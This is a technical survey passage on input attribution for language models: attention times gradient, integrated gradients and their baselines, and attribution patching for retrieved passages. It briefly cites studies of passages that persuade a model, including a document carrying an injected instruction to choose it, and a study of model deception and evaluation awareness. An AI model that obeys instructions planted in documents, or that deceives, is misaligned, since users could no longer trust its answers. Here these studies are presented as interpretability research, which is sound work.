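Attention times gradient separated the supporting and interference facts from the irrelevant text much more clearly, giving the facts far higher scores whether the answer was right or wrong.

This is good evidence that the method filters out text unrelated to the question. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the labels mark which sentences are relevant, not which ones the model used. Tang and colleagues count both supporting and interference facts as "critical", so a method could score well without distinguishing them. They also compute the loss on the correct answer even when the model gave a different one. When the model is wrong, the score therefore estimates which tokens affected the probability of the correct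 answer, and it can miss what led to the answer the model gave.

Tang and colleagues subtracted the gradient of the loss from the embeddings of the low-scoring tokens, then measured attention again. Attention to the critical tokens rose almost tenfold. They interpret this as the removal of noise, but subtracting the gradient of a loss is also the standard way to reduce that loss. The change pushed the model towards the correct answer, which could by itself have increased attention to the relevant facts. They did not delete the low-scoring tokens and check whether the answer stayed the same, which would have been a more direct test of the scores.

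They also turned the procedure into a training method, which raised the model's average on LongBench-E, a set of long-context tasks, from 48.6 to 50.9. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 48.7. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from code completion, and scores on document question answering rose by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

### The memory cost

An attention matrix has one entry for every pair of positions, so its size grows with the square of the context length. Tang and colleagues had to store these matrices and their gradients for every layer, and with eight GPUs of 92 gigabytes each they could not go beyond 12,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 matrices. At 12,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the weights take about 295 gigabytes and the gradients take as much again. At 64,000 tokens the total would be about 17 terabytes, so the longest contexts in their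 test needed far more memory than they had.

A passage-to-answer score needs only one row of each matrix per answer token, because the gradient for the weight that the answer position puts on token j is the dot product of j's value vector with the gradient at the head's output. At 64,000 tokens, a row has 64,000 entries and the full matrix has about 4.1 billion. Tang and colleagues' score uses only pairs of a context token and an answer token, so a different implementation could have avoided their limit. The full matrices are needed only to trace information through intermediate positions.

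For longer contexts, Tang and colleagues replaced the score with the L2 norm of the gradient at each token's embedding, and treated tokens with a norm at or above the average as critical. They argue that the norm is proportional to attention times gradient, and show that the two are correlated. Their derivation covers a single attention layer and ignores an embedding's effect through the token's value. It also assumes that the gradient with respect to an attention weight grows as the weight grows. This assumption fails in the bridge example, where B's year has twice the weight of A's year but a gradient of the same size.

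The substitute is still useful for finding relevant text. Its 30 highest-scoring tokens included more critical tokens and fewer irrelevant ones than attention's did. But it is the same gradient norm that MIRAGE uses, and it can't show whether a token pushed the model towards an answer or away from it.

### Later uses, and raw attention as a substitute

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to diagnosing wrong answers. They gave models short texts, averaging 229 tokens, with multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. For 500 examples, they marked the evidence needed for the answer and measured flows between parts of the prompt. They report five flows as shares of their total. When Qwen3-4B was asked what caused an event or what resulted from it, the flow from the evidence to the chosen option was 17% for correct answers and 12% for wrong ones. The flow from irrelevant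 text was 9% for correct answers and 13% for wrong ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues then blocked attention from the options to the evidence. Blocking it in layers 1 to 24 reduced accuracy on these questions from 83% to 58%, while blocking it in later layers changed nothing. This supports the scores, but the results for questions about what a new action would lead to do not fit as well. The evidence still had an 11% share for correct answers to those questions, yet blocking attention to it in the early layers left accuracy at about 53%. The evidence might have reached the answer through the words of the question, or some answers might have changed without changing average accuracy. Measuring the target score for each question would help distinguish these explanations.

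In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used attention times gradient to analyze how worked examples in a prompt can mislead a model solving mathematics problems, then switched to raw attention to save computation. In one case, the model copied the number 160 from an example about jars of coins into its solution to a different problem. They computed scores for every word the model wrote, because an example can affect the final answer indirectly by changing the reasoning.

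A backward pass at every step took too much computation for regular use, so Yan and colleagues instead used each token's attention to itself. A high value suggests that the token contains little information from the words around it. Their method stops the model from attending to such tokens in the examples when it generates its next word. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA (algebra problems) and from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K (school math problems).

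Xu, Pan and colleagues also use attention times gradient to study finished reasoning, but they use raw attention as a "lightweight proxy" while the model is writing. If too little attention goes to the question or to earlier reasoning, their method increases it. This and a second change, in the later layers, together raised one model's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 54.9% to 66.7%. They describe the causal link between the saliency patterns and the improvement as suggestive.

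These gains show that changing attention can improve answers, but neither result compares raw attention's ranking of tokens with that of attention times gradient. In the bridge example, raw attention gives B's year 0.6, A's year 0.3 and the question words 0.1. This order matches that of the absolute scores only because the two years have values of equal size. If the question words received 70% of the attention, they would rank first while still contributing nothing to the target score. Tang and colleagues found a large share of attention on irrelevant documents, which suggests that this is a practical problem in long contexts.

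## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many inputs along a path from a baseline, which represents the absence of some text, to the real prompt. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the real prompt. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and researchers still use it widely on language models. Its scores depend on the baseline, and there is no obvious baseline for text.

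### Averaging along a path

Let F be the target score, x the numbers in the real prompt's embeddings, and x′ the matching numbers in the baseline. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the prompt. The score for the i-th number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of F with respect to xᵢ, at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

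IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [slope of F with respect to xᵢ, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1 to m

A token's score is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its embedding. Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. With a baseline of zeros and a single step, the formula becomes gradient times input.

Averaging the slope along the path from baseline to input helps when the score has flattened out at the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the function rises from 0 to 1. Its slope at 2 is 0, so gradient times input misses the whole effect. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change.

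The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the bridge example. Suppose the term for B's year in the softmax is multiplied by a factor. As the factor rises from 0 (the year is absent) to 1 (the year is fully present), the slope of the target score falls from 10.5 to 1.68. The average slope is 4.2, which equals the effect of deleting B. Using only the slope at the real prompt would give an estimate of 1.68.

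### Completeness and the number of steps

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from how the scores are built. At each small step along the path, slope times distance gives the change in F, and the small changes add up to the total. The equality is exact for the integral but only approximate for the sum, so a gap between the two sides shows that there are too few steps. In the flattened example, the true change is 1:

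| Steps | Integrated gradients | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true change, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the gap and adding steps if it is too large. The check requires only one extra run, at the baseline.

Individual token scores can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because an overestimate for one token can offset an underestimate for another. Percentage gaps are also misleading when F(x) and F(x′) are nearly equal, which can easily happen with a contrastive target.

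Extra steps seem to improve the attributions' total more than their ranking of words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) tested the method on BERT, an older model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap between the attributions' total and the actual change in the model's output from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after the top 20% of words are masked, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

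### Dividing the total among tokens

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so a method that assigned the whole change in output to the first token of the prompt would also satisfy it.

In the bridge example, removing both years leaves only the question words, which have a value of 0. The target score falls from 1.2 to 0, so the two years must share a total of 1.2. There are several ways to divide it:

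| Method | B's year | A's year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove B, then A | 4.2 | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Remove A, then B | 3.4 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, with both fading in together | 4.9 | −3.7 | 1.2 |

All three are complete, but integrated gradients gives B more than the effect of removing it, whether it is removed first or second. This is because both years are only partly present for most of the path, and the head gives more weight to the question words.

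Every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total attribution, but different paths may divide it differently among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. That is a reason to prefer the straight line, but its scores can still disagree with ablation results.

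A token can receive zero credit even when the answer depends on it. Suppose an answer needs two pieces of evidence and is only as strong as the weaker one, so the output is min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0, although setting either to zero would reduce the output to zero. Averaging over the two orders of removal would give each a credit of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

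Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Scores from these methods cannot reliably show whether a small change to an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Across all models a reasonably flexible network could represent, a user may do no better than guessing. For example, if a function of one input rises along the path and then falls back to its starting value, the input gets a score of zero, even if the function is falling steeply at the end.

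The theorem describes the worst case, and it concerns small changes near the real input, not the full change to the baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in trained models on eight tabular and image datasets. They recommend running the model repeatedly on inputs with the changes of interest, which for a context token means ablating it.

### The baseline as part of the question

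When only one thing moves to the baseline, there is nothing to divide, and completeness makes its score equal to the effect of that change. The answer then depends entirely on what the change is. For passage B, three possible baselines give these results:

| Baseline for B | What changes in the head | Score at baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is absent | B's weight falls from 0.6 to 0 | −3.0 | 4.2 |
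| B's attention score equals that of filler | B's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | −1.6 | 2.8 |
| "1932" replaces "1936" | B's value changes from +4 to −4 | −3.6 | 4.8 |

All three values are correct, but they measure different effects. As before, 4.2 is the effect of deleting B, and 4.8 is the effect of replacing its year. The 2.8 is the effect of B attracting more attention than an ordinary word, while its content stays the same.

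Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters in a model of a fly's visual system, where every type of connection could be tested by intervention. The intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average from other stimuli. Gradient estimates designed for this replacement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the intervention's results, while estimates designed for setting the signal to zero had a correlation of only 0.13. A language model may behave differently, but the mismatch between estimate and intervention would arise in the same way.

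### Baselines for text

Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input element by element, so the two must have the same number of token positions. An embedding baseline can therefore only replace a passage, not delete it. The replacement tokens still take part in attention unless the experimenter also masks them.

| Baseline | What it compares the text with | Did training include it? | Length and positions |
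|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros | Usually not | Unchanged |
| Padding embedding | The filler used to make texts equally long | Usually only where the model ignores it | Unchanged |
| Mask embedding | An unknown token | Yes, in models trained to fill in masks | Unchanged |
| Mean embedding | The average of the vocabulary | No | Unchanged |
| Neutral passage | Real text with no bearing on the answer | Yes, as ordinary text | Needs trimming or padding to match |
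| Minimally altered passage | The same passage with one fact changed | Yes, as ordinary text | Unchanged if the token counts match |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledged that a row of zeros is not a valid text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure with this baseline in LLaMA-3.2. In one prompt, "Columbia" should explain why the model predicts "liberal", but integrated gradients gave large scores to the first few tokens instead. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on those tokens, which often attract attention regardless of their meaning. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

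Normalisation is probably one contributor. These models rescale each position's numbers to a standard size before processing them, so a tiny change to a nearly zero embedding can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues also used the L2 norm of each token's scores instead of their sum, which discards the signs and breaks completeness.

Their wider tests had mixed results. They zeroed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much the correct word's log-probability fell. On text completion with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, integrated gradients scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 1.12, where higher is better. On translation with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, integrated gradients scored 1.34 and gradient times input scored 1.17.

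Padding raises a different problem because its effect depends on the attention mask, which determines which positions the model ignores. If the mask hides the padding, the model treats the passage as absent; otherwise, it processes an embedding that training may never have adjusted. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a model's uncertainty on medical exam questions, uses other exam questions as baselines. It trims or pads them to match the original prompt's length and keeps that prompt's attention mask and positions, so the model processes any added padding as if it were text.

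A software default can also hide the choice of baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline of the software library Captum in one analysis and sets every token's ID to 0 in another. An ID of 0 refers to an actual token, which in GPT-2's vocabulary is the exclamation mark, rather than to a zero embedding.

Using a neutral passage as the baseline avoids strange embeddings, but the passage's own content affects the scores. If a paragraph about gardening replaces passage B, each of B's tokens is scored relative to the gardening word in the same position, so a different paragraph would give different scores. *XU-RS* reduces this dependence with Expected Gradients, which averages the results over several baselines.

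The minimally altered passage suits the question of why the model answered 1936 rather than 1932. Only tokens that differ from the baseline can receive a score, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for the rest. If B's year is the only difference, it gets the full 4.8 and "tunnel" gets zero, even though the model might have ignored the year if the sentence had been about something else. Testing whether "tunnel" mattered requires another baseline, perhaps one that says "bridge" instead.

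*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) supports altered baselines for medical data. It treats the same patient's data without the disease as the perfect baseline, and finds that errors grow as the baseline moves from that data towards zeros. But it measures error against the scores from the disease-free baseline, so the result shows that similar baselines give similar scores. It doesn't establish that the disease-free baseline is right for every question.

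### Whether the question and instructions should move too

The experimenter also has to decide which parts of the prompt to move to the baseline. To measure what the passages contributed, it is usually best to leave the question and instructions unchanged. The scores then add up to the effect of the passages when the question and instructions are fully present. If the question moves as well, part of the total is attributed to the question, and the question is only partly present along most of the path.

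Fixed tokens always get a score of zero, whether or not they influenced the answer. For example, the instruction to use only the supplied passages may be why the model relied on B at all.

Setting tokens' scores to zero after computing integrated gradients can give different results from keeping those tokens fixed along the path. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for words that lead a model to classify a text as a test. It interpolates from a baseline of zero embeddings in 50 steps, then sets the scores of the instruction tokens to zero. The embeddings of those tokens still varied along the path and affected the gradients of the other tokens. The remaining scores also no longer add up to the full change in the model's output.

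In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. For a chat model, the baseline should probably also keep the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's turn, since without them the model may not treat the prompt as something to answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the token scores account for nearly the whole output. For retrieved passages, a baseline score far from zero can still be useful. If the baseline replaces the passages with neutral text and keeps the question intact, its score shows which year the model favors from memory. Suppose the score is −2 at the baseline and 1.2 with the passages. The passages then account for a shift of 3.2, which is larger than the final score because the model favored 1932 without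 them.

### Paths through embeddings that match no word

Even if both ends of the path are real text, the points between them are not. The point halfway between the embeddings of "1932" and "1936" may not be the embedding of any token, and the model's gradients there may be weak evidence of how it handles words. Three variants of the method change the path to address this problem.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the path close to real words. Starting from the input word, their method repeatedly picks a nearby word and adjusts its embedding so that every number in it still moves steadily towards the baseline. The adjusted points are near words but not exactly on them. On a small version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

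That advantage depended on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token as their baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized version for all three models on all three sets of film reviews.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) point out in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that the chain of words can also wander and leave large jumps. Their version places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a word near each one. The median completeness gap was 30% to 110% for the original discretized method and 15% to 31% for theirs. Both ranges are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues considered adequate.

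Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage, a task closer to retrieval than sentiment is. When they masked the top-ranked half of the tokens, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742 with their method, 0.732 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.724 with the discretized version. The differences are small, and their method changed both the path and the baseline, which went from padding to mask.

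Enguehard's concern was the sentence as a whole. If every word moves at once, the partly changed words may together mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the text fixed. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

score of word i = F(real text) − F(text with word i masked)

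The scores from sequential integrated gradients no longer add up to the effect of masking everything. More importantly, each word's score approximates the effect of replacing that word with a mask token and running the model again. With enough steps, the method therefore gives the same ranking as leave-one-out ablation with a mask token, but it needs several backward passes per word, while ablation needs one ordinary run. Enguehard reports that 2,000 film reviews took about five days on one GPU for each of the two larger models.

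Ordinary integrated gradients saves computation when many tokens move together. For a prompt of 12,000 tokens, 300 steps take far fewer runs than 12,000 separate ablations. However, the credit for each token depends on the path.

### Mask against padding

Enguehard prefers the mask token because training adjusts it to stand in for any word, while an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to a particular word. On a set of film-review sentences named SST2, comprehensiveness was as follows:

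| Model | Integrated gradients, padding | Integrated gradients, mask | Sequential, padding | Sequential, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Using the mask token as the baseline improved the results of ordinary integrated gradients far more than those of the sequential version. However, the test may have changed along with the baseline, because the results for gradient times input, which uses no baseline, also differ between the two sets of measurements. For that method on BERT, masking the top words changed the predicted class's log-probability by −0.263 in one set and −0.454 in the other. Enguehard may have replaced the top words with whichever token served as the baseline, in which case each baseline was tested using its own token.

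Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, got the opposite result. They used a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals, and tested the attributions by removing words. The mask baseline was slightly but consistently the worst of four at identifying important words, although it had the smallest completeness gap. The zero, padding and mean embeddings performed about equally well, and they chose the zero embedding with 300 steps. They also found no general benefit from the sequential method, which took ten times as long and helped only on very short texts.

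Sinha Roy and Kundu give a further reason to prefer the mask token as a baseline. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, their classifier's output was 0.05 to 0.08 when every token was a mask token and 0.69 to 1.12 when every token was a padding token. Mask is therefore the more neutral baseline for that classifier, but this result doesn't show that using it gives each word the right credit. All these tests also used older models built for classification or for selecting answers from a passage.

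### Do autoregressive models lack a meaningful baseline?

Most chat models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and their training normally involves no mask token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that integrated gradients therefore has no meaningful baseline in such models. The models never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information, so their responses to these embeddings may provide little information about the real tokens.

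Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. Madsen and colleagues argue that the mask therefore means "no information at this position" to the model, which makes it a suitable baseline. They also say that the path from the mask to the real token consists of states the model was trained on.

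That last claim is too strong, because training included masks and real tokens but not mixtures of the two, such as an embedding that is 30% "1936" and 70% mask. This doesn't matter much when we interpolate only one token, since completeness makes its total attribution depend only on the model's outputs at the two endpoints. But if we interpolate a whole passage, the way attribution is divided among its tokens depends on the mixtures in between, which the model didn't see in training.

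A mask also carries some information, because it marks a place where a token belongs, and the model has learned to predict that token from its surroundings. In "the tunnel opened in [mask]", the context still indicates that the missing word is probably a year. Masking the year therefore measures the effect of the specific year, while deleting the sentence would also remove the information that a tunnel opened.

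Autoregressive models lack a trained blank token, but ordinary text can serve as a baseline that resembles their training data, such as a neutral passage or a passage with a different year. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses altered text as the baseline for both kinds of model, even though the masked diffusion model has a mask token. It averages gradients over internal activations rather than embeddings, but the choice of baseline is the same.

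The evidence that a trained baseline gives better scores is mixed. RoBERTa's original training used masks, yet the mask baseline was the worst of the four that Aghababaei and colleagues tried. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language models, reports that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, and gives both masked and zero embeddings as examples of baselines. Madsen and colleagues define four measures of interpretability for Steerling-8B, but all four concern a layer that represents human-readable concepts, and none compares input-token scores with the effects of masking those tokens.

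An engineer could give an autoregressive model a blank token by fine-tuning it on partly masked text. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from this than from using masks throughout training. Fine-tuning would also change the model, so the scores would explain the fine-tuned model, not necessarily the one that gave the wrong answer.

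## Attribution patching applied to retrieved passages

Attribution patching compares two runs of a model on prompts that differ in one passage or one fact, and estimates how much each internal activation contributed to the difference between the two answers. The second prompt has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients, but attribution patching can score activations in every layer as well as the input embeddings, so researchers can trace information from a passage through the model.

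### The algorithm

Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the method as a fast substitute for activation patching, which needs a new run for every activation it tests. In the bridge example, the original prompt is the one that led to "1936". In the partner prompt, passage B says that the tunnel opened in 1932, and everything else is the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the partner prompt and store its activations.
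2. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
3. Take one backward pass through the original run from the target score, here the logit of "1936" minus the logit of "1932". This gives the gradient at every stored activation.
4. At each layer and position, subtract the partner's activation from the original one, multiply each difference by the matching gradient, and add up the results.

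estimated effect = Σ (original activation − partner activation) × gradient

A positive result means the original activation favored 1936 more than the partner's activation would have. At the embeddings, the formula is gradient times input, with the partner's embedding first subtracted from the input, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A logit-based target suits the method because most patching effects are roughly additive in logits but not in probabilities, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

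For a context of n tokens and a model with L layers, testing one activation per position and layer takes n × L true patches. Testing each attention head separately takes n × L × H, where H is the number of heads per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so five passages of 100 tokens would need 16,000 extra runs, or 512,000 to test each head separately. Attribution patching replaces these runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. It avoids even more runs when testing individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion possible patches for a 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B.

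Nanda recommends using the estimates to choose which activations to actually patch, as do Kramár and colleagues. Patching the 20 with the largest estimates adds only 20 runs. This corrects estimates that were too high, but it misses any important activation whose estimate was close to zero.

The backward pass must also run through all the later layers. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) describes code that cut the gradient at every layer, which left only each head's direct effect on the output. In a check on 1,600 heads, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.36 with the cut and 0.84 without it.

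### Two estimates in the bridge example

In the invented attention head, B's year has a weight of 0.6 and a value of +4. Replacing "1936" with "1932" changes the value to −4. The gradient with respect to the value is the weight, so the estimate is 0.6 × (4 − (−4)) = 4.8. The estimate equals the true effect because only the value changes.

Suppose that the partner run differs only in B's attention score, which falls from 1.79 to the filler's score of 0. The slope is B's weight times the gap between its value and the head's output, or 0.6 × (4 − 1.2) = 1.68. The estimate is 1.68 × 1.79 = 3.01, but the true effect is 2.8. They differ because the softmax makes the target score a curved function of B's attention score, so the slope changes as that score falls. Zhang and Wang (2026) reduce such errors with a second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

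### Edges between components

A score for a component does not show where its output went. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore scored edges, which are the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The method, edge attribution patching, takes the difference at the sending component and the gradient at the receiving one:

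edge score = Σ (sender's original output − sender's partner output) × gradient at the receiver's input

The same three passes produce all the edge scores, but the usual version only covers edges within a position and sums their scores across positions. To find out which context token mattered, an engineer needs a separate score for each position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) added edges between positions through attention. Each link has three edges, one for the query from the reading position and one each for the key and value from the position it reads. The attention score compares the query with the key. In the bridge example, the key edge from B's year measures how its attention score affects the answer, and the value edge measures how its content does. Haklay and colleagues first recompute the head's output exactly with the patched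 query, key or value, and use the gradient only from there on. This would give the correct 2.8 for the change in attention score, since the target is linear in the head's output. Kramár and colleagues use a similar correction.

Haklay and colleagues also ranked edges in GPT-2 small in two ways on a task about names, once by adding scores over positions, so that positive and negative scores could cancel, and once by adding their absolute values. Of the edges in the top 1%, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one rule on different samples of data. A sum over positions can also rank an edge with many small effects above an edge with one large effect, just as it can favor a long passage.

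### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and named the result EAP-IG. It keeps the difference between the two runs but replaces the single gradient with an average over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

EAP-IG score = Σ (sender's original output − sender's partner output) × (1/m) × Σₖ [gradient at the receiver's input, for blend k]

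They used five steps. If B's attention score in the bridge example rises evenly from 0 to 1.79 along the path, five steps give an estimate of 2.89, closer to 2.8 than the single-gradient estimate of 3.01.

Averaging also allows targets that a single gradient can't handle, such as the commonly used Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. This divergence is at its minimum of zero in the original run, so all its gradients there are zero and ordinary edge attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Averaging avoids this problem because the blended prompts have non-zero gradients.

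Taking more steps does not make EAP-IG converge on the effect of a true patch. A true patch changes one activation and the later activations that depend on it, while EAP-IG computes gradients on blends of the two prompts in which every differing token has changed. At the embeddings, this calculation is integrated gradients with the partner prompt as the baseline, so the token scores add up to the whole difference between the two runs, but scores deeper in the model are not guaranteed to do so.

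Hanna and colleagues instead kept a small set of high-scoring edges, gave all the other edges their values from the partner run, and checked whether GPT-2 small still behaved as before. On six tasks, the sets found with EAP-IG did at least as well as those found with the single gradient, and sets based on true patching sometimes did better than both. This shows that the method can find a set of edges that preserves the model's behavior, but not that it ranks context tokens correctly.

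### Reading a map of layers and positions

Researchers often arrange the scores in a grid with one row per layer and one column per position. Each score is usually for the residual stream, the list of numbers at a position that each layer updates. The table below is an invented example for the bridge question that treats the model as linear. Passage A comes first, and the two prompts differ only in the year in passage B.

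| Layer | A's year | B's year | "open" in the question | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

Only the first row gives the effect of the tokens themselves, in this case of B's year being "1936" instead of "1932". The later rows give the effect of whatever information has reached each position. The word "open" is the same in both prompts, so its 1.9 in layer 10 reflects information about B's year that attention had copied to that position.

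Each row of this map adds up to 4.8 because each describes the same difference at a different stage. In a real model, the row totals vary. Nanda found that the estimates were poor for the whole residual stream but good for the outputs of most individual heads and layers. A real map is therefore better evidence about where information moves than about exact amounts.

A's year scores zero because A is the same in both prompts, not because A had no influence. As with integrated gradients, unchanged text gets no score at the embeddings. A's activations in later layers are also unchanged, because A comes before B and no position can attend to later ones. Measuring A's influence requires another partner prompt, in which A changes.

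Actual patching experiments show the same movement between positions. Nanda patched GPT-2 small on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a version with "Mary" as the second subject. In early layers, the effect was at the second subject. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved directly to the last token. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies how models count items hidden in a long text, traced a similar movement. In a Qwen model, it restored the items' activations at layer 9, then disrupted retrieval at layer 24 and the answer at layer 30. Restoring an equal amount of ordinary text had almost no effect.

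van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give a clear case of a position whose score concerns another part of the text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", asked for the capital of Uganda, and measured whether the model added a citation. The partner prompt had an irrelevant document and the same question. Patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question's text had not changed. That activation seems to have recorded that the document mentioned the same country.

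### Finding a partner for a real failure

*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that ordinary edge attribution patching and EAP-IG both need a partner prompt aligned with the original. Benchmarks supply such pairs, but an engineer investigating a wrong answer from a deployed system has only the original prompt and has to write the partner. The engineer could change one fact in the suspect passage, or replace the passage with a neutral one or one that supports the right answer. The choice of partner changes what is tested, as the choice of baseline does.

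Changing one fact is the most precise option, but it also changes which tokens the prompt mentions. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models raise the logits of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Replacing "1936" with "1932" therefore changes both the claim about the tunnel and which year gets this boost. A control pair with the same two years in an irrelevant sentence would show how much of the effect comes from the mention alone.

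Replacing the whole passage changes many things at once, and first-order estimates add up their separate effects. Suppose a filler word replaces B's year, so its value falls from 4 to 0 and its attention score from 1.79 to 0. The estimated effects are 2.4 for the value and 3.01 for the attention score, or 5.41 together. The true effect of both changes is only 3.6, because attention to B's year matters less once its value is zero. Better estimates of the separate effects would hardly help, since the true ones, 2.4 and 2.8, still add up to 5.2.

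The partner also has to change the answer, or at least move the target score substantially, because otherwise there is little difference to explain. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used true patching to study multiple-choice questions. They kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly with a neutral sentence but switched to the promoted wrong answer with a persuasive passage. In a second task, the model chose the best of four retrieved web documents. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to one document urging the model to choose it, and again kept only the cases where the choice changed. This selection gives clear comparisons, but the results may not hold for failures in which several passages each contribute a little.

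When no suitable prompt exists, the activations can come from another model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does this for conflicting facts learned in training, copying activations from a model trained without the conflict. This is rarely necessary for errors that start in the context, because an engineer can usually edit the retrieved passage.

### Passages of unequal length

The formula subtracts activations position by position, so the positions have to correspond. Suppose the original passage begins "The tunnel opened in 1936" and its replacement begins "After long delays, the tunnel opened in spring". If each word and the comma is one token, the fifth position holds "1936" in one prompt and "the" in the other. If the passages differ in length, the question after them is misaligned too. Counting positions from the end of the prompt aligns the question, but its tokens are still at different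 distances from the start in the two runs, and that difference alone can change their activations.

Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

- **Matching the lengths in advance.** van Dort and Heuss built irrelevant documents with the same structure and the same number of tokens in the subject and object. They also limited the patching analysis to one sentence template.
- **Extending the shorter text.** *The Point of No Return* (2026) applies attribution patching to sentences in which a model commits to a deception. If the honest alternative is too short, it adds further honest sentences, pairs the tokens in order and sums the scores over the whole sentence.
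- **Patching only the last position.** Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used contexts of varying length and patched only where the model was about to answer.
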